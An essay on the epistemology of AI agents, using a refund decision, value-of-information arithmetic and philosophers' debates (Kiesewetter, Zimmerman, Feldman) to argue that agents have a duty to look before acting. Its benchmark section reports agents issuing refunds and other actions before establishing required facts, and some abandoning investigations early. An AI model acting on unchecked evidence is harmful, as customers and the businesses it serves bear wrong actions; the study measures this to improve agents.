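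The agent learns for certain only that this program printed this figure when it ran on these files. This output supports the total only if the agent has reason to think the program is correct. An agent that accepted every printed result would fully satisfy the condition of automatic endorsement but would report the wrong total.

A simple check would have revealed the mistake: if the program had also printed the number of invoices it counted, the agent would have seen 9,850 instead of 10,000. The count is a new observation, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's standard the check adds support. But a check written by the same model may repeat its mistake. If the model tested the program on made-up invoices for amounts such as "250.00", the program would pass. Romanchuk and Bondar warn of a similar problem when one language model approves another's work.

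They go too far in claiming that better models can't help because even an ideal model would produce only claims. If accountants had checked the last 1,000 programs a model wrote for such sums and found 990 correct, that record would be a good reason to trust the next one. The paper's classes also count database queries as observers, but a model may have written the database entry. Trusting the entry because it came from a database would be the mistake the paper describes. An agent would do better to track what each result depends on, which for the total means the invoices, the program and any checks.

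### Acquiring, transforming and probing

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply Kirsh and Maglio's idea to AI agents and distinguish three kinds of epistemic action. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, transform evidence it has into a more useful form, or probe something to get a revealing response. They illustrate the general idea with a Rubik's Cube, which a player can turn around as a whole to see another face without changing the puzzle.

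An agent can do all three in a sandbox if the harness gives its programs access to the company's network. A program that downloads late invoices from the accounting server acquires evidence, and one that adds them up transforms it. If the manager wants to know whether the payment software would pay the same invoice twice, the agent could probe a test copy of the software by submitting a made-up invoice twice.

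Downloading the missing invoices adds to the agent's evidence on any theory. The dispute about logical consequences concerns transforming evidence the agent already has. Liu and colleagues write that a new representation can help an agent use evidence that was already present, which is close to Smithies's view of what experience does. They also say that longer reasoning doesn't help when the form of the evidence hides what matters. That isn't quite true of the invoices, since the agent could have added them up in its reasoning, though slowly and with a high risk of error. By contrast, no amount of reasoning would reveal the colours on a hidden face of the cube.

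The dispute over Tetris was about the same difference. In Kirsh and Maglio's version, each shape came into view gradually from the top of the screen, and rotating it early could expose the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They counted this as an epistemic action. Destefano and colleagues object that it doesn't fit Kirsh and Maglio's definition, because no mental work could have revealed the hidden part, so rotating the shape saved the player none. In Liu and colleagues' terms, rotating a shape early acquires evidence, while rotating one already in full view transforms evidence.

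The same test, with the same response, can be a probe or a calculation depending on what the agent already has. If the payment software runs on a bank's server and the agent can't see its code, submitting the invoice twice is an experiment, and the result is new evidence. If the agent has the complete code and all the settings, the result already follows from them, just as the total follows from the invoices.

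A simulation that the agent writes is a calculation in this sense. Liu and colleagues mention an example of Zahavy's in which an agent cuts the cable of a simulated lift to see what happens. The outcome follows from the rules of the simulation, so it is evidence about real lifts only if those rules are accurate. If the simulation left out the emergency brakes, the lift would fall every time, and the agent would not learn from repeating the test that a real lift would probably stop.

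## An agent deciding on a refund: what it owes to records it has not read

The agent that booked the closed hotel either acted against evidence it already had or failed to look before paying. We can use a refund decision to compare these two accounts with numbers.

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop charged her twice for the same order and asks for the second payment back. The shop's agent has her message and the refund policy in its context window. It hasn't yet opened the payment record for the second charge, which shows whether the charge is a duplicate or pays for a separate order, but it can do so in about a second. The agent looks up records by number, so unlike a web search, the lookup doesn't depend on choosing the right words.

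According to the *unread-record view*, the record is part of the agent's evidence even before the agent reads it, and its contents determine what the agent ought to do. The agent ought to refund the charge if the record shows a duplicate and refuse if it shows a separate order. One argument for this view is that the agent relies on the payment records as Otto relies on his notebook, and has good reason to trust them.

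According to the *duty-to-look view*, the record is not evidence until the agent reads it, but the agent should read it because it already has evidence that the record exists, would settle the question, and is easy to open. This view is compatible with Feldman's, which counts only what a person is currently thinking of as evidence. It is also compatible with views that count stored memories and exclude only what the agent has never read.

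### What the look-up is worth

Suppose 85% of such complaints are correct. The shop scores a correct refund at +10, a correct refusal at 0, refusing a refund that is due at −10, and refunding a legitimate charge at −60. Opening the record subtracts 0.2 from the score.

| What the agent does | If the charge is a duplicate (85%) | If it is not (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds at once | +10 | −60 | −0.5 |
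| Refuses at once | −10 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Opens the record, then decides | +9.8 | −0.2 | +8.3 |

The customer is probably right, but refunding at once is still a poor choice because one wrong refund cancels out six correct ones. Refusing at once is much worse. Opening the record carries a penalty of 0.2, but it lets the agent make every correct refund and avoid the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues give the general rule, which they trace to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. An agent should look if

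expected value of its best choice after looking − cost of looking > expected value of its best choice now.

Before subtracting its cost, looking is worth 8.5, and the best choice without looking is worth −0.5. The information is therefore worth 9, and the agent should look whenever looking costs less than that.

The same rule shows how sure the agent must be before it can skip the look-up. Let p be the probability of a duplicate and c the amount that looking takes off the score. Looking first scores 10p − c, refunding at once scores 10p − 60(1 − p), and refusing at once scores −10p. Looking is therefore better than refunding when c is less than 60(1 − p), and better than refusing when c is less than 20p. With c at 0.2, the agent should open the record unless the probability of a duplicate is above 99.67% or below 1%.

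These figures are for a record that is always right. If it were wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the charge was a duplicate, looking first would still score 7.0. If it were no more accurate than a coin toss, opening it would lower the score by 0.2.

Liu and colleagues point out that the rule also depends on what the agent would do with the information in the record. An agent that would issue the refund whatever the record contained would gain nothing by opening it. But that would be a strange reason to excuse the agent from looking, since it ought to look and then act on what it finds.

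### A correct refund made without looking

Suppose the agent refunds the charge at once, and the unread record would have shown a duplicate. The customer gets the money she is owed, and the shop saves 0.2. On the unread-record view, the agent did what its evidence supported. On the duty-to-look view, it took a risk it should not have taken, and the refund was correct only by luck.

The second verdict looks better when the agent handles many complaints in the same way. Out of 1,000 complaints, it would refund 850 correctly and 150 wrongly, for a total score of −500. An agent that opened every record would score 8,300. The first agent would take no more care over its correct refunds than over its wrong ones, and it could not tell them apart when it paid.

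Defenders of the unread-record view could add a separate duty to check. Kiesewetter notes that even philosophers who tie obligations to the facts can accept such duties. For example, a journalist may be obliged to double-check a story before publishing it unless she knows for certain that it is true. The agent would then have been right to refund the charge but wrong not to check first.

This gives a sensible verdict, but the unread record does little to explain it. The agent's duty to check depends on how uncertain it was, given what it had read. The record adds only that the customer should get her money, which is true on either view because the shop owes it to her whether or not anyone has opened the record.

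The two views also differ about what the agent should believe. On the duty-to-look view, an agent that is 85% confident in the customer's complaint before it looks at the record meets Feldman and Conee's standard for justified belief, because its confidence fits the evidence it has. Its mistake is to pay on that basis. On the unread-record view, if the record shows a separate order, that confidence is unreasonable from the start, even though nothing the agent has read suggests a problem with the complaint.

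### Jackson's three drugs

An example from Frank Jackson raises a further difficulty for the unread-record view. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) uses it to argue against objectivism, the view that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they don't know.

Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which. She should clearly give him drug A. But objectivists have to say she ought to give him whichever of B and C is the cure.

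Some objectivists reply that Jill would be to blame for giving B or C, even if one of them is what she ought to give. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves her without guidance. She can't aim to give the drug she objectively ought to give, because she doesn't know which it is, though she knows it isn't A. If rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, a rational objectivist in Jill's position would have to rule out A, the safe drug, and take a 50% risk of killing John.

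Limiting the relevant facts to ones somebody could find out doesn't solve the problem. Thomson later defended roughly this limit, but Kiesewetter replies that a doctor who accepted it would face the same dilemma if she knew that somebody, somewhere, could identify the cure.

The refund has the same structure as Jill's choice. If the charge is a duplicate, refunding it at once scores 10 and opening the record first scores 9.8. If it isn't, refusing at once scores 0 and opening the record first scores −0.2. Either way, one of the two immediate choices scores 0.2 more than opening the record, just as either B or C is certain to be better than A. An agent that accepted the unread-record view could work this out in advance and conclude that it ought not to open the record, which is absurd.

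A defender could reply that an agent may be unsure what its own evidence is and can find out by opening the record. But the agent has to use the 85% estimate, which leaves the record out, to decide whether finding out is worth 0.2. It therefore decides to look based on exactly the evidence it has according to the duty-to-look view.

Philosophers who reject objectivism can still run into this problem, depending on how they describe a person's perspective. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* mentions one option, on which a fact can be a reason for someone only if they are in a position to know it. An agent that can open the record in a second is arguably in a position to know what it shows. If that is enough to make the record's contents a reason for or against the refund, the agent again has a reason it can't follow until it opens the record.

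### What Zimmerman's theory requires

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman defends the Prospective View, which holds that people ought to do what is prospectively best, meaning the best bet given the values at stake and their evidence. This can differ from what is actually best and from what they believe is best.

NDPR's review of *Living with Uncertainty* describes a version of Jill's case in which drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be best, and the available evidence indicates C. The refund case has the same structure if the charge is a duplicate but the agent has wrongly concluded that the customer is lying. Refunding at once is then actually best, refusing is best given what the agent believes, and opening the record is prospectively best. On Zimmerman's view, the agent therefore ought to open the record.

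That result assumes that the unread record isn't part of the agent's evidence. Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* explains that Zimmerman's probabilities are the degrees of belief a person is warranted in having "given the evidence available to her". If "available" covered every record the agent could open, the Prospective View would become the unread-record view and would no longer recommend looking. It gives the right answer about Jill only because she cannot find out which drug is the cure.

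Kiesewetter reads Zimmerman as basing a person's obligations on their present evidence. Kiesewetter accepts this view of what someone ought to do now, but not of what they ought to do later.

### What the agent ought to do a minute later

Suppose it is 10:00 and the agent has until 10:01 to decide. Kiesewetter proposes that what the agent ought to do at 10:01 depends on the evidence it would have by then if it looked for evidence as it should. If the record shows that the charge is a duplicate, it is already true at 10:00 that the agent ought to refund it at 10:01. But the agent ought not to refund it at 10:00, before checking the record.

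The proposal explains the appeal of the unread-record view. The contents of an unread record can affect what an agent ought to do, but only later, and only because the agent ought to read the record first.

Kiesewetter's main reason for the proposal is that it makes sense of advice. Suppose the agent asks a supervisor what it ought to do. She has read the record, which shows a separate order, and answers, "You ought to refuse." If the agent's obligations depended only on the evidence it had when she spoke, her answer would be false, because that evidence supported opening the record. On Kiesewetter's account her answer is true, since the agent will have her information by the time it acts.

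Zimmerman instead holds that people who ask for advice want to know what they would be obliged to do later if they and the adviser both acted as they should in the meantime. Kiesewetter objects that some advisers don't act as they should. Suppose Jill asks a colleague who knows which drug is the cure, and he just shrugs. If he had acted as he should, he would have told her, and she would then have been obliged to give the cure. So on Zimmerman's reading, the answer to her question can't be the safe drug, although she should plainly give it. Kiesewetter proposes asking only what would be true if Jill herself acted as she should.

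Under the proposal, the duty to refund depends on a duty to look. Kiesewetter argues that whether to look *now* depends only on present evidence, so there is no infinite regress in which each duty to look depends on another.

Kiesewetter also doesn't count everything a person could have found out. In one version of the example, Jill has good reason to spend the evening searching medical journals, which turn out to contain nothing useful. A former colleague has just discovered which drug is the cure, but Jill has no reason to call him. Kiesewetter holds that she still ought to give the safe drug the next day. Similarly, a note filed under another customer's name might prove that the charge was a duplicate. Even though the agent could open the note in a second, it has no reason to, so the note doesn't affect what it ought to do.

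An agent's own delay can change what it ought to do. Suppose the agent must decide by 10:05 and the record takes three minutes to load. At 10:00 it ought to start loading the record. If it does nothing until 10:04, it can no longer read the record in time, so it ought to refund the charge even if the record shows a separate order, because −0.5 is better than −8.5. This may seem too lenient, but it doesn't excuse the delay, and an agent that has run out of time should still make the better bet.

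### Whether the duty to look is epistemic

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of duty this is. In 1998, Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued that people have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about any claim they aren't certain of. An epistemic duty concerns what someone should do as a believer, apart from any practical benefit. Feldman disagreed in a passage from 2000, quoted in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, holding that morality or self-interest, not an epistemic duty, decides when someone should look for more evidence.

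The refund case fits Feldman's view well. Suppose a wrong refund scored 0 instead of −60, perhaps because the shop could always get the money back. Refunding at once would then score 8.5, slightly better than the 8.3 for looking first. The agent would be just as uncertain about the charge, but it would no longer have a good reason to open the record. Hall and Johnson could say that the epistemic duty remains but practical considerations outweigh it. That is possible, but the duty would then make no difference to what the agent should do.

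Other philosophers try to combine the two positions. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps Feldman and Conee's account of justified belief and adds a separate epistemic duty to acquire evidence. McWilliams, in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that even traditional evidentialists are probably committed to more than a duty to match their beliefs to the evidence they have. The duty-to-look view doesn't depend on who is right. It requires only that the agent ought to look, and the potential loss to the shop and its customer is enough reason to do so.

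### When the record is expensive to open

Suppose the bank has archived the record and charges a fee equivalent to 12 points to retrieve it. Looking first would score 8.5 − 12, or −3.5, so refunding at once is the best of the three choices. On the duty-to-look view, the agent ought to refund the charge without opening the record.

If the archived record still counts as evidence and shows a separate order, the unread-record view gives a different answer, which is that the agent ought to refuse the refund, even though finding this out would cost more than the information is worth. Defenders of the view could say that the record fails the condition of easy availability, but they would then need to say how expensive a record can be to retrieve before it stops being evidence.

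The duty-to-look view also has a limit, which is 9 in this case and depends on the stakes. If a wrong refund scored −6 instead of −60, refunding at once would score 7.6, and the information would be worth only 0.9. An agent facing a fee of 2 ought to retrieve the record when a wrong refund scores −60 but not when it scores −6. A duty to search can naturally depend on the stakes in this way, but it would be much stranger if the same record, at the same fee, were part of the agent's evidence only when the stakes were high.

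### If the agent already knew what was in every record

Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018), in *New humans?*, argue that technology can extend what people know, and that this would change their ethical obligations and personal rights. The NDPR review of the book containing their chapter says that obligations "would seem to expand considerably" if smartphones and search engines were part of what their owners know.

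Suppose the shop's agent can open the records of 2 million charges, of which 1 in 1,000 is a duplicate. If it already knew what was in every record, it would know that 2,000 charges were duplicates, though most of the customers had never complained. Kiesewetter assumes that knowing a fact is enough to make it part of one's evidence. Combined with extended knowledge, his theory would lead to the unread-record view, and it would follow that the agent ought to refund all 2,000 charges now, without opening any of the records.

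It is much more plausible that the shop owes the money and that the agent has to look for duplicates when it has a reason to. For example, if the payment system broke down last Tuesday, the agent may have to search that day's charges for duplicates, even if nobody has complained. The shop then can't excuse itself by saying that nobody read the records it had on file.

Good tools do expand obligations on this view, because they lower the cost of looking. Suppose a human clerk has to fetch each record from another building, at a cost of 5. By the earlier formulas, the clerk should look only if the probability of a duplicate is between 25% and about 92%. For the agent, the range is 1% to 99.67%. If a duplicate is 95% likely, the clerk may refund the charge at once, but the agent ought to open the record first.

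### A benchmark that counts only established facts

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents establish the facts they need before they act. In its main example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. Before issuing the refund, the agent must identify the right charge and establish that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund.

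They count an action as supported only if the agent has established every required fact beforehand, either from the task description or by using its tools. A fact that is true and easy to look up doesn't count until the agent has established it. An agent that refunds the right charge for the right amount still fails if it didn't establish every required fact first. Reading the record of one charge doesn't establish anything about another, even if the amounts are identical.

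The benchmark has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. In 86 of them, the agent only judges a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate and then decide whether to act. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses. Each of the ten configurations attempted every case three times.

In the 131 cases that called for a single action, agents made 37.0% to 66.9% of their attempts before the evidence was complete, depending on the configuration. These cases required more than six look-ups on average, so an agent could make most of them and still count as acting early. When agents completed the evidence before acting, nine of the ten configurations succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of cases, and the tenth in 83.3%.

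Agents also made the opposite mistake, which is like refusing the refund at once. In 175 cases, the right response was to investigate and then do nothing, but the agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of them. Reducing one mistake can make the other more common. When GLM-5.2 ran in a different harness, it acted too early in 29% of single-action cases, down from 66%, but it never acted in 37%, up from 1%.

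The failures don't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding the rules. When Lin and colleagues gave three configurations all the evidence for 100 cases and asked whether a proposed action was allowed, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When the configurations had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the same cases. Part of this gap comes from having to work out the action, since the gap was usually much smaller in a later test that supplied the proposed action both times. In that test, the gap was about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' own harnesses.

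Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases and tested three configurations, none of which used Claude or GPT. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they had used the tool that normally returned the missing record. They had usually searched in roughly the right place, so an agent can meet a duty to look and still fail to respond properly when it finds nothing. The result doesn't prove that the agents noticed the record was missing before they acted.

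Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 14% to 23% of runs. Perhaps this assurance drew their attention to the missing record or made them suspicious, instead of making them more willing to act.

The benchmark requires an agent to stop if it can't establish a necessary fact. The refund calculation doesn't always support this. If the payment record were missing, the calculation would still favor refunding the charge, which scores −0.5, over refusing, which scores −8.5. But the agent might be able to pass the complaint to a human colleague. Suppose this scored 4 if the charge was a duplicate, less than for a refund because the customer would have to wait, and −2 if it wasn't. The average would be 3.1. The agent should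 clearly pass the complaint on, even though, like Jill's safe drug, this is certain not to be the best choice given all the facts.

Lin and colleagues build the duty-to-look view into their scoring, so the results can't prove it. Someone who held the unread-record view could count an early refund in the same runs as correct if the record supported it. The results do show that agents often act before they have read what they need, so the choice of view matters in practice.

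Their rule is also stricter than the value-of-information rule, because it requires the agent to check every necessary fact, however likely the fact is and however much checking lowers the score. An agent that was 99.9% sure of a duplicate would fail for skipping a look-up, even if the expected gain was less than the 0.2 points the look-up takes off its score. Companies may still prefer the strict rule, because an agent's confidence can be wrong. If the agent is 99.9% sure of complaints that are correct only 85% of the time, skipping the look-up lowers its average score from 8.3 to −0.5.
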